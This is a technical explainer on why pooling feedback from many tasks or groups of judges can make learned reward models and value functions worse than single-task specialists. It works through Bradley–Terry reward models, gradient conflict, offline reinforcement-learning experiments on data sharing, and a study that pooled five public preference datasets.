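# When pooling feedback from many tasks and people makes learned reward and value models worse

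## What pooling feedback means and how it can do harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on judgements of their output instead of a hand-written definition of success. It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer questions. They then collect preference data, in which a person or another AI system chooses between two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

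Pooling feedback means training one model on combined feedback from several tasks, subject areas or groups of people. For example, a developer may combine comparisons of maths solutions, computer code and casual conversation, some from paid annotators and some from volunteers. Pooling is attractive because feedback is expensive, related tasks have much in common, and one model costs less to run than ten. But a pooled model sometimes performs worse on a task than a model trained only on that task's feedback.

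### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response, and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a score. Judges supply choices and not scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the scores of responses a and b, then

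P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for response a gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. When the judge did choose a, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if it is in the right direction and 2.13 if it is in the wrong direction. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

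Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the data include no comparisons between responses to different prompts. Even within one model, a score of 3 for a proof need not mean the same thing as a score of 3 for a joke.

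Developers use the scores by having the language model write responses to many prompts and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for differing from the starting model limits how much it can exploit errors in the scores.

Some newer systems, called generative reward models, produce text instead of a single number. They write out their reasoning before judging the two responses. They also learn from preference data, so the same questions about pooling apply to them.

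### Value functions

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a value function does a similar job. An agent, such as the program controlling a robot, picks an action in each situation, or state, it encounters. Some actions bring reward only later, so the agent needs to estimate future reward. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking it in the current state and then following a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor between 0 and 1. An action has a separate Q-value for each task. For example, a leap may have a high Q-value for a robot that has to jump and a very low one for a robot that has to run.

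A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a value function scores a situation with more still to come. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) explains how the two are connected. If a language model is rewarded only at the end of a response, with no discounting, the value of a half-written response is the average score of its possible completions, which depends on the policy that writes the rest.

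The training targets also differ in a way that matters for pooling. The Bradley–Terry loss compares scores with a choice that a judge has made. Many value functions learn instead from their own estimate for the next state, so a mistake about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

### Worse than what?

A specialist is a model trained only on one task's or one group's feedback. Negative transfer means that the pooled model does worse on a task than that task's specialist. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) defined this formally in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Under their definition, negative transfer occurs when a training algorithm has a higher error on the target task with the other data added than with the target task's data alone. The algorithm has to stay the same, because otherwise the change of algorithm might account for the worse result. In *Ensemble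 Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026) measure the gain from pooling as the reduction in loss divided by the specialist's loss. If the specialist's loss is 0.50 and the pooled model's is 0.55, the gain is −10%.

Comparing a pooled model only with the untrained model does not show whether pooling did harm. Suppose a model picks the better of two maths solutions 60% of the time before training on any feedback, 75% after training on a pooled dataset, and 80% after training on the maths feedback alone. Anyone who looked only at the first two figures would call pooled training a success, because it added 15 points, but the pooled model is 5 points less accurate than the one trained on maths feedback alone.

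How much harm pooling appears to do depends on how good the specialist is, which in turn depends on how much data the task has. A specialist trained on a few dozen comparisons has learned very little, so almost any related data will help. With a hundred thousand comparisons, it may have little left to learn, and even slightly different data can do damage. Wang and colleagues therefore treat negative transfer as relative to the amount of labelled data for the target task.

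The result also depends on what the experimenter holds equal. One design keeps all of a task's own examples and adds those from the other tasks. Developers usually face this choice, but it gives the pooled model more data and normally more computation. The other design fixes the total number of examples. If six tasks share 100,000 examples equally, the pooled model trains on about 17,000 from each, while each specialist trains on 100,000 from its own task. If the pooled model does worse on a task, the cause may be the missing 83,000 examples rather than harm from the other tasks. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for models that reason about images, includes both designs, with one mixture cut to 100,000 samples to match the single-category runs and a full mixture of 600,000.

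Comparisons between mixed models and specialists also need to account for computation. *Maco-RL* (2026) compares one mixed model, which used about 12,600 hours of processor time, with three specialists that used a similar total of about 13,100. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), five specialists built on the smaller of two base models used 5,220 hours together, more than the mixed run's 3,042, but no single specialist used more than 1,824. The choice of stopping point can also bias the comparison. In *Maco-RL*, each specialist's score comes from its own best point in training, whereas the mixed model's scores on all three tasks have to come from a single point.

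### Three ways pooling can hurt

The hardest problem to fix is contradictory labels on the same visible input. Suppose two groups of judges read the same prompt and the same two responses, and one group always prefers the brief response while the other always prefers the detailed one. The reward model's training data includes the text and the choice, but not the group. Hidden context is anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't in the model's input, including the judge's identity and the criterion the judge applied.

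On such data, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of judges who made each choice. With an even split, both responses get the same score, even though every judge was certain. With a split of 80 to 20, the majority's response scores 1.39 higher, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. When these scores are then used to guide a language model, they favor the majority's response every time. A specialist model for either group would have ranked that group's pairs correctly.

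More data of the same sort would only measure the 80/20 split more exactly. A larger model would not help either, because a function of the visible input can give only one answer to each question. The remedy is to give the model the hidden context or train separate models. By contrast, if judges share a preference but occasionally pick the wrong response by accident, more labels do make that preference clearer.

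Tasks can also compete for shared parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, even when their labels never clash. A maths prompt and a safety prompt look nothing alike, so a model could in principle learn the right judgement for each. A small one may not have room. Khan (2026) puts a limit on this in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*. Let C be the most information that a model's shared internal representation can carry about its input, and let R measure how much the tasks' correct answers overlap. Then

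total useful information, summed over the tasks ≤ C + R.

Overlap helps because the same stored information serves several tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, R is zero and they divide C between them. Ten unrelated tasks that split 20 bits get 2 bits each on average, and adding ten more cuts the average to 1 bit. Keeping every task at its old level would require capacity to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

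A larger model fixes the problem here. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) reports the same remedy for translation systems, where serious interference arose mainly in models that were very small for the amount of data. Adding data without adding capacity does not fix it. But a larger model can also remove the benefit of pooling, which a task with little data of its own may have needed. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) shows that in a simple linear model with enough shared capacity, each task can end up with exactly the solution that a model trained on that task alone would have found, so pooling neither harms nor helps.

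The third danger is an unbalanced mixture. If a developer simply combines the datasets, each source counts in proportion to its size, as Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) note in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. If one source supplies 90,000 comparisons and another 10,000, the first gets nine-tenths of the weight, and the model drifts towards it. Reweighting, which changes how much each example, source or task counts, can correct this. One common rule, which Shaham and colleagues study, raises each source's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. T = 1 leaves the mixture unchanged, and T = 2 turns the 90/10 split into 75/25.

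Reweighting the added data cannot always prevent harm. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, call negative transfer weak if it occurs at some particular weight for the added data, so a different weight might avoid it. They call it strong if every weight above zero hurts performance on the target task, in which case it is better to leave the added data out.

Added data can also change which situations and actions a model learns about. This matters most when an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Estimates for actions missing from the record are unreliable, so many algorithms keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Adding another task's records changes the behaviour that the policy has to stay close to. When Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) added all of a simulated robot's running data to its jumping data, its average return on jumping fell from 1,575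 to 885 (*Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

Adding data from the underrepresented task can fix this third problem, but adding data from the dominant source makes it worse. A larger model may have more capacity for the underrepresented task, but it doesn't correct the imbalance in the data.

### One training step on a mixture

A short calculation shows how one task can lose ground while the mixture as a whole improves. The gradient of a task's loss lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Write g for task A's gradient and h for task B's. Let A have weight w in the mixture, let B have weight 1 − w, and let η be the step size. After one step on the mixture,

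change in A's loss ≈ −η [w (g · g) + (1 − w)(g · h)].

The dot product g · h multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for any number of tasks. The g · g term is the progress A makes from its own data, and it can only lower A's loss. The g · h term is the effect of B's data on A. When g · h is negative, the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, and a change that improves one task makes the other worse. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls these conflicting gradients.

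Take g = (1, 0) and h = (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so g · g = 1, and g · h = −0.8. Trained alone, with w = 1, task A lowers its loss by η per step. The mixture gives the following:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.10η | −0.10η |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.08η | −0.28η |

With equal weights, A improves at a tenth of its solo speed. Halving its weight would slow it to half speed even if B's gradient were unrelated to A's, with a dot product of zero. The conflict with B removes another four-tenths of the solo speed. With weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, A's gradient contributes 0.4 to its improvement but B's takes away 0.48, so A's loss rises by 0.08 times the step size. The mixture's weighted loss still falls, by 0.136 times the step size, so a developer who watched only that figure would see steady progress. A's loss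 rises whenever its weight is below four-ninths, or about 0.44.

Gradients of unequal length make this worse. If h kept its direction but were three times as long, A's loss would rise by 0.7η even at equal weights. A also becomes more vulnerable as it approaches its best setting, because g shrinks. The term for A's own progress shrinks with the square of g's length, while the term for B's interference shrinks only in proportion to it. So late in training, B can undo some of what A has learned. Whether the damage lasts depends on the causes above. If some setting of the parameters suits both tasks, both gradients can vanish there, and the conflict has only slowed training. With contradictory labels or too little capacity, there may be no such setting, and training settles on a compromise.

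The formula is an approximation for small steps. Yu and colleagues (2020) point out that it can overstate the gain to the dominant task and understate the damage to the other where the loss surface curves sharply. It also describes loss on the training data, not accuracy on new examples. Jiang and colleagues found that conflict does not always lead to negative transfer, which can also occur without conflict. Their explanation for the harmless cases is that an opposing gradient can keep a model from overfitting. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) reports almost no correlation between how much gradients conflict and how well tasks generalise. A negative dot product is therefore a reason to train a specialist and compare, but it cannot replace that comparison.

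## Simulated robots: sharing data between tasks in offline reinforcement learning

In an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2021), a simulated robot lost almost half its jumping return when it was also trained on running data. Every reward in the pooled data was correct for the task that used it, so the loss must have come from something about the added data other than contradictory labels.

### Learning from a fixed record

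In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed record of what an earlier policy, called the behaviour policy, did. An online agent instead learns by acting and observing the results. Offline learning suits robotics and medicine, where trial and error is slow or dangerous. Each entry in the record is a transition, which consists of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

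An online agent that overrates an untried action will try it and find out. An offline agent cannot, which is why many offline algorithms hold the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. In general terms, they look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − α D(π, β).

Here J(π) is π's return as estimated from the record, β is the behaviour policy, D measures how far π's actions diverge from β's, and α sets how heavily to penalise that divergence. Yu and colleagues mostly used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which applies the penalty indirectly by lowering the Q-values of actions missing from the record and raising those of actions in it.

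Suppose one robot has records from several tasks. The physics is the same in all of them, so a step recorded during a run also shows what would happen if the robot took that step while trying to jump. Only the reward differs. If the reward is a known formula, a program can recompute it for the new task, which is called relabelling. In the walker experiment, the reward for running forward is the forward speed, and the reward for running backward is the negative of that speed. The reward for jumping is ten times the height gained, minus the horizontal speed. All three also subtract a small penalty for effort. A step at a forward speed of 2, with the body 0.1 above its starting height, gets a reward of about +2 for running forward, −2 for running backward and −1 for jumping.

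The network also receives a label for the task, so no context is hidden and these three rewards do not contradict each other. The network can give the same action a high value for one task and a low value for another.

### More data, worse jumping

The walker is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Yu and colleagues used three datasets for it: "medium" data from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data from everything a policy did while training to that level, and "expert" data from a fully trained policy. They trained with CQL on each task's own transitions, and then on the relabelled transitions from all three tasks.

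| Scenario | Task (data) | Own transitions | Return, own data | Return, all data | Divergence, own data | Divergence, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medium-replay | Run forward | 109,900 | 999 | 966 | 3.70 | 10.39 |
| | Run backward | 109,980 | 1,299 | 1,148 | 4.55 | 12.70 |
| | Jump | 109,511 | 1,603 | 1,225 | 3.57 | 15.89 |
| All medium | Run forward | 27,646 | 297 | 849 | 6.53 | 11.78 |
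| | Run backward | 31,298 | 208 | 600 | 4.44 | 10.13 |
| | Jump | 100,000 | 351 | 776 | 5.57 | 21.27 |
| Mixed | Run forward (medium-replay) | 109,900 | 590 | 701 | 1.49 | 7.76 |
| | Run backward (medium) | 31,298 | 615 | 757 | 1.91 | 12.2 |
| | Jump (expert) | 5,000 | 1,575 | 885 | 3.12 | 27.5 |

Sharing all the data raised the return in five of the nine rows. It helped all three tasks with medium data, lifting the average from 285 to 748, but hurt all three with medium-replay data. The steep loss on jumping came in the mixed scenario, where sharing combined 5,000 expert jumping transitions with more than 25 times as many weaker running transitions. Both running tasks improved, but the loss on jumping was larger than their combined gains, so the average fell from 927 to 781.

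The own-data runs may not be specialists in the strict sense. Yu and colleagues describe them in one place as single-task training and in another as multi-task training without data sharing, which could mean one network for all three tasks. Running forward scored 999 in one scenario and 590 in another, on datasets of the same type and size, which suggests that either the other tasks interfered through a shared network or results varied a good deal between runs. The comparison within each row is safer, because the two runs differ only in the data each task received.

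Yu and colleagues attribute the loss in performance to the distance between good behaviour for a task and the behaviour in its enlarged dataset. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies make the same choices with the same probabilities. For jumping with expert data, it rose from 3.12 to 27.5, the largest value in the table. But the divergence rose in every row, including the five where performance improved. For jumping with medium data, it almost quadrupled while the return more than doubled. A high divergence is therefore a warning sign, but whether it does harm depends on other quantities.

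### What the guarantee depends on

A result about offline learning brings those quantities together. It gives a return that the learned policy will reach with high probability:

J(π) ≥ J(β) − c/(1 − γ)² · E[√((D + 1)/n)] + α/(1 − γ) · D.

In this formula γ is the discount factor, c is a constant, n is the number of recorded transitions from a given state, and E averages over the states that the learned policy visits. (The main text of the paper omits the 1 next to D, which the appendix includes.)

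J(β) is the return of the recorded behaviour, β. Sharing data changes J(β) because β then describes a mixture of the task's own data and data from other tasks. Running earns little under the jumping reward, so adding running data to an expert jumper's data lowers J(β), which is the starting point for the guarantee. If the task's own data is poor, the added data may raise J(β) instead.

The middle term is sampling error, the risk of being misled by a small dataset. It shrinks with more data and grows with greater divergence. Four times as many transitions from a state would halve it if the divergence stayed the same. The term is also multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, so small datasets are especially risky in tasks where rewards arrive late.

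The last term is a gain. Copying the recorded behaviour incurs no penalty, so the algorithm departs from it only if the estimated return rises by at least as much as the divergence penalty. However, this gain is measured from J(β), which may have dropped.

These terms can make a policy worse even when the pooled data is correct. Suppose expert jumpers reached some state 100 times and crouched every time, while runners reached the same state 900 times and always stepped forward. For the divergence that CQL uses, a policy that always crouches has D = 1/β(crouch) − 1. Pooling the data lowers β(crouch) from 1 to 0.1, which raises D from 0 to 9.

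Pooling does not change the sampling error, because the record contains 100 crouches both before and after. The error depends on √(1/100) = 0.1 before pooling and on √(10/1,000) = 0.1 afterwards. If 300 of the runners had also crouched, the record would contain 400 crouches and the error would be half as large.

Pooling raises the penalty for crouching from zero to 9α. Suppose crouching is worth 5α more than stepping forward. With the jumpers' record alone, the policy crouches every time, because nobody in that record did anything else. With the pooled record, the policy that maximises J − αD crouches only about a third of the time. It would crouch every time only if crouching were worth at least 20α more than stepping forward. The runners' records are accurate and carry the right rewards, but they make the best action rare in the pooled record, and the algorithm penalises rare actions.

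The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so it could not have predicted a return of 885. It does explain why the added data could hurt the expert jumper's performance so much. The jumper's own dataset was small, good and narrow, and most of the added data showed other behaviour.

### Choosing which transitions to share

If the harm comes from particular transitions, a developer can leave those out and keep the rest. Yu and colleagues first tried sharing a transition only when it brought the recorded behaviour closer to the learned policy. This rule was too strict because it excluded data that would have reduced sampling error while only slightly increasing the divergence between behaviour and policy.

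Their full method, conservative data sharing, treats the choice of data as part of the optimisation. It looks for the policy and the mixture of records that together give the highest J − αD. An exact search is impractical, so the method uses a conservative Q-value, which is the ordinary Q-value minus α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1). The subtraction is large when the learned policy favours an action that is rare in the record. For each target task, the procedure runs as follows:

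1. Train a conservative Q-function for the target task.
2. Compute the conservative Q-values of the task's own transitions and take a chosen percentile as the threshold.
3. Relabel the other tasks' transitions with the target task's reward and compute their conservative Q-values for that task.
4. Add the transitions that reach the threshold.
5. Improve the policy and the Q-function on the enlarged dataset, then select again with the new estimates.

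In practice, Yu and colleagues replaced the strict cut-off with a weight between 0 and 1. A transition at the threshold gets a weight of 0.5, and the weight approaches 1 as the transition's value rises above the threshold. In the non-image experiments, each batch for a task contained 64 transitions from that task and 64 from the other tasks.

As one would expect, data from more similar tasks mostly received higher weights. For a robot arm learning to open a door, data from closing the door received an average weight of 0.46, while data from opening a drawer received 0.10 and data from closing a drawer 0.02. The difference was smaller when the arm was learning to close a drawer. Data from opening the drawer received 0.35, and data from the two door tasks received 0.26 and 0.22.

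Yu and colleagues tested the method on the mixed walker data and in three other domains. In the first, a robot arm opened and closed a door and a drawer. In the second, a four-legged "ant" walked to different goals in a maze. The "directed" version of the maze data assigned each recorded path to the goal nearest its end, while the "undirected" version spread the paths among goals at random. In the third, a robot arm used camera images to lift seven objects and place objects on three fixtures.

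| Setting | Own data | All data | Conservative data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, average return | 927 | 781 | 1,014 |
| Door and drawer, success | 33.4% | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Large maze, undirected | 13.3% | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Large maze, directed | 19.2% | 20.6% | 24.6% |
| Medium maze, undirected | 21.6% | 22.9% | 36.7% |
| Medium maze, directed | 17.0% | 12.4% | 18.5% |
| Lifting and placing, success | 60.8% | 66.4% | 74.8% |

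Selective sharing had the highest average of the three in every setting, but results varied by task. On the walker, it cut the divergence for jumping from 27.5 to 2.91 and raised the return from 885 to 1,418. That recovered most of the lost return, but training on the expert data alone had reached 1,575. Running backward also scored lower than with its own data, 565 against 615. The walker's average was still higher than without sharing, entirely because running forward rose from 590 to 1,058. Several of these differences, and some of those in the mazes, are within the margins of error.

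The camera-based tasks show the benefit more clearly. Sharing all the data more than doubled success at lifting a banana, from 20.0% to 41.8%, but reduced success on all three placing tasks. Success at placing an object in a bowl fell from 80.3% to 70.8%. Selective sharing raised success at banana lifting further, to 53.1%, and left no placing task more than half a percentage point below its result with only its own data.

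No method did best on every task, although conservative data sharing was the most dependable. The cautious first version was slightly ahead on the walker, averaging 1,022, but failed completely in three of the four maze settings. HIPI, an older method, assigns each transition to the task where it has the highest estimated value. It did best on jumping, at 1,604, but averaged only 32.8% on the door and drawer, about the same as no sharing.

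Yu and colleagues found the same effect as with CQL when they repeated the door and drawer tasks with BRAC, an algorithm that explicitly penalises divergence. Sharing all the data cut the success rate for opening the drawer from 21.8% to zero, while selective sharing raised it to 28.5%.

Conservative data sharing also needs tasks with the same dynamics and a reward function that can score any transition, and a developer may lack either one. The dynamics must match because a new reward cannot correct a next state that would not have occurred in the target task. For example, a robot with heavier legs would land somewhere else. *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (2026) studies the harder case in which the source tasks' dynamics, rewards and starting states may all differ from the target's.

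### When the rewards are missing

A reward function is often hard to obtain, since people may have to label each transition by hand. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried a crude substitute, giving every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, the lowest available.

Their experiments with the hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, help to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of the added behaviour. The experiments started with 10,000 labelled transitions and added a million more. All the records came from one task and varied only in quality, so differences between tasks could not affect the results.

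| Own data | Added data | Own data only | All, true rewards | All, zero rewards | Selected, true rewards | Selected, zero rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 38.9 | 9.9 | 41.2 | 33.2 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 102.8 | 95.9 | 110.9 | 101.2 |

Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score by about 12 points whether the rewards were true or all zero. Since the labels made almost no difference, the behaviour in the added data must have done the harm. Adding random data to medium data improved the score with true rewards but cut it by two-thirds with zero rewards, so in that case the labels caused the damage. Selecting the data with the 2021 method fixed both cases, even with zero rewards. Adding expert data to random data helped enormously with almost any method.

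Yu and colleagues (2022) explain the results as a trade-off between bias and sampling error. Giving unlabelled data zero rewards biases the estimates, but the extra data reduce sampling error. In their bound, the bias grows in proportion to how far ahead the agent must look, while sampling error can grow with the square of that distance. A large amount of unlabelled data can therefore help in a long task despite the false labels. In theory, the false labels also do no harm if the unlabelled data have the same mix of states and actions as the labelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theoretical case for unlabelled data to a more general class of value functions.

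On the door and drawer tasks, labeling the shared data with zero rewards led to a higher average success rate (56.4%, or 71.2% with selection) than using a trained reward predictor (41.0%). The predictor's results also varied widely between tasks, with 99.3% success at closing the door and none at opening it. A predictor trained on few labels will sometimes overestimate rewards, and the policy then learns to favor the situations the predictor overrates. A label of zero is never too high when the true rewards are zero or more.

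### Keeping everything and penalising uncertainty

Selection discards some data that might have been useful. In *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep all of the relabelled data and change the penalty instead. They train several Q-functions from different random starting points, and these tend to disagree more where the record contains fewer similar examples. The method subtracts a multiple of the spread in their estimates from the estimated value, and further penalizes actions outside the record.

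In the earlier example, this penalty depends on how often anyone crouched, not on how often they crouched relative to stepping forward, so the runners' 900 steps don't weaken the evidence about crouching. Bai and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified setting in which rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They show that adding data never increases the uncertainty about an action in this setting. Irrelevant data doesn't change the bound on the policy's shortfall, and data that covers good behaviour for the target task tightens it.

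The experiments covered twelve tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The arm had to reach for a different corner in each task, so its movements varied widely between tasks. Sharing all the data with CQL did badly there, while sharing with the uncertainty penalty beat training on the task's own data alone in every setting. Sharing with the penalty also generally helped on the walker, especially when the target task's own data were poor. It added little to expert data, which already covered good behaviour.

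These results favour the newer method over conservative data sharing, but Bai and colleagues had to write their own version of the older method because its code was not public, and they set it to keep only the top 10% of shared transitions. Their theorem covers linear models, whereas a large neural network may spread errors from one part of the data to another. Their method still needs a known reward and the same dynamics across tasks.

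### Do larger networks remove the problem?

The walker networks were tiny by current standards, with three layers of 256 units. If the tasks were only competing for network capacity, a larger network should help. Two later projects trained much larger value functions on many tasks at once.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, trained one network of up to 80 million parameters on recorded play from 40 Atari games. The network reached 77.8% of human performance when trained on 400 million transitions of mediocre play, which averaged 51%, and 114.1% when trained on two billion transitions of better play.

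Larger networks helped only in combination with other design choices. An older type of network got worse as it grew, while the type that Kumar and colleagues adopted improved. They also changed the loss, training the network to predict probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single Q-value with squared error. With their largest network, this raised the median score from 59.5% to 98.9% of human performance. They suspect that games with larger values had dominated the shared gradients under the squared error.

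Kumar and colleagues did not train a separate network on each game, so we can't tell from these scores whether pooling harmed performance on any of the 40 games. Each main result also comes from a single run. Pooling did appear to help with new games. When they adapted the pooled network to five of these, using a small amount of data from each, it scored 45% better on average than the same network trained from scratch.

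Each game's transitions trained only that game's outputs, although all the games shared the layers underneath. Moves in one game were never relabelled as moves in another, so they could not make a good action in the other game look rare, as shared data had done for the walker.

The conservative penalty made shared data a problem for the jumper, but removing it is a poor remedy. Without it, the overall score here fell from 114.1% to 13.5%. In a smaller test with six games, removing it lowered the score only from 223.4% to 188.3%. The two tests used different networks, so the number of games may not be the only reason the drops differ.

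Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) did compare pooled agents with specialists in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. They trained agents online on 283 tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and scaled their value networks up to a billion parameters. They used a loss like the one Kumar and colleagues used, and gave the network a learned description of each task. On average, the pooled agents beat the specialists. Specialists stopped improving at around 64 million parameters, while pooled agents kept improving beyond 250 million. Gradient conflict also became less common as the networks grew. This is good evidence that a larger network reduces competition for parameters.

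Pooling raised the average score but still caused negative transfer in more than half the games, even with a method designed to prevent interference. On 26 Atari games, the mean score relative to humans rose from 0.667 for specialists to 0.849 for the pooled agent, yet the pooled agent scored lower on 15 of them. The specialist score for one of the 15, Ms. Pac-Man, looks like a misprint, and excluding that game leaves 14 of 25. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 960 to 105. Boxing alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the rise in the mean, because the score there went from −0.1 to 45.1 and a human scores only about 12.

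Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not explain when tasks help each other. Tasks for the same robot body usually helped each other, but mixing tasks for different bodies sometimes brought no benefit and slightly slowed learning.

Their agents could also try an action and see what happened, which an offline learner cannot do. When Nauman and colleagues trained on a fixed record for 80 tasks, the online version did nearly 20% better than the offline one. On 15 new tasks, starting from the pooled network's weights worked better than giving a fresh network the old transitions. They suggest that weights can carry over what the network has learned without creating a mismatch between the recorded behaviour and the new task, though they leave the cause open.

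Neither project tested a large network on relabelled data like the walker's. The crouching example suggests that a larger network alone would not be enough, because even a table with a separate entry for every state and action would incur the higher penalty for crouching. *DaCe-DT* (2026) still describes gradient interference as a fundamental challenge when one policy learns many tasks from fixed records.

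### What carries over to language models

Relabelling is the step that transfers least well to human preferences. A program can check whether a drawer is shut, and it can often check a final answer in maths or run tests on computer code. No formula can turn one person's choice between two jokes into the choice another person would have made, or into a verdict on which joke is safer. A developer who wants to reuse those comparisons for another purpose must buy new judgements or keep the old ones. If the developer keeps the old ones, the pooled data may again contain contradictory labels, in addition to any harm from an unsuitable mixture.

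A constant label is no substitute either. When a robot's rewards are never negative, a label of zero represents the worst outcome. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so giving both responses zero would train the reward model to score them equally.

The robot's failure also does not carry over directly to reward models. Fitting scores to comparisons involves no penalty for straying from recorded behaviour. When developers later train a language model on those scores, the penalty is for straying from the starting model, which does not change when comparisons are added to the reward model's data. The divergence figures for the walker are therefore weak evidence of how much pooling will harm a reward model. A closer parallel is a language model that learns directly from a fixed collection of responses and has to stay near them. There, many casual answers could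 make a careful proof look unusual, much as the running data did to the crouch.

The selection method suggests a more general practice of judging data by its value to each target task instead of accepting or rejecting a whole source. Data from opening a drawer was nearly useless for learning to open a door, but it helped with learning to close the drawer. But for language-model feedback, the value of an example usually has to come from a learned model or a test on held-out comparisons. The reward predictor's failures are a reason to prefer the test when the target task has enough labels for one.

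## Five public preference datasets in one reward model

Zeng and colleagues tested whether one reward model could work for five public preference datasets. They trained a specialist model on each dataset and a pooled model on all five, then counted how often each model scored the preferred response higher in held-out comparisons. Their paper first appeared in December 2023 and was last revised in October 2024, so the models are small by today's standards.

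Two of the datasets come from the AI company Anthropic. For the first, people chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. For the second, people tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful of two replies, so the other reply counts as the preferred one. OASST1 contains conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked for the OpenAssistant project. WebGPT contains comparisons of answers from an OpenAI model that could search the web, and the fifth dataset, also from OpenAI, contains comparisons of summaries.

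The training sets ranged from 17,106 comparisons for WebGPT to 92,858 for summaries. To balance them, Zeng and colleagues drew 40,000 from each, which meant repeating the WebGPT and OASST1 examples more than twice and leaving out over half of the summary comparisons. Every training batch had 16 pairs from each source. An unbalanced mixture therefore can't explain the results, and the most likely remaining causes are contradictory labels and competition for parameters.

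### Accuracy

The three main base models were Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, from an open family built for research, and Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. An appendix adds a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Each cell below gives the specialist's accuracy, then the pooled model's, in per cent.

| Test set | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 67.8 / 65.0 | 68.1 / 66.5 | 73.1 / 72.1 | 75.3 / 73.9 |
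| Harmlessness | 69.1 / 64.6 | 70.8 / 66.7 | 74.8 / 72.7 | 74.8 / 73.9 |
| OASST1 | 62.4 / 60.1 | 60.9 / 63.4 | 63.6 / 64.6 | 66.0 / 65.4 |
| WebGPT | 65.7 / 66.0 | 64.9 / 64.5 | 67.1 / 72.0 | 67.1 / 72.0 |
| Summaries | 62.6 / 57.5 | 62.3 / 59.0 | 68.7 / 69.3 | 71.2 / 69.6 |
| Mean | 65.5 / 62.6 | 65.4 / 64.0 | 69.4 / 70.1 | 70.9 / 70.9 |

(The means come from the rows, because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match them.)

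With the smallest base model, pooling lowered accuracy on four of the five test sets, including a 5-point drop on summaries. With the 7B model, the pooled version was more accurate than the models trained on single datasets on three of the five. Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models have enough capacity to learn diverse preferences, while smaller ones have difficulty doing so.

The 13B results weaken that conclusion. The pooled model again lost to the specialists on four test sets, and its mean matched theirs only because it was almost 5 points ahead on WebGPT. Without WebGPT, the pooled model trailed on average at every size, by 3.7 points with the smallest base model, 1.6 with the next, 0.4 with the 7B and 1.1 with the 13B. The gap was smaller with the two largest models, but most of the apparent benefit of pooling came from one dataset.

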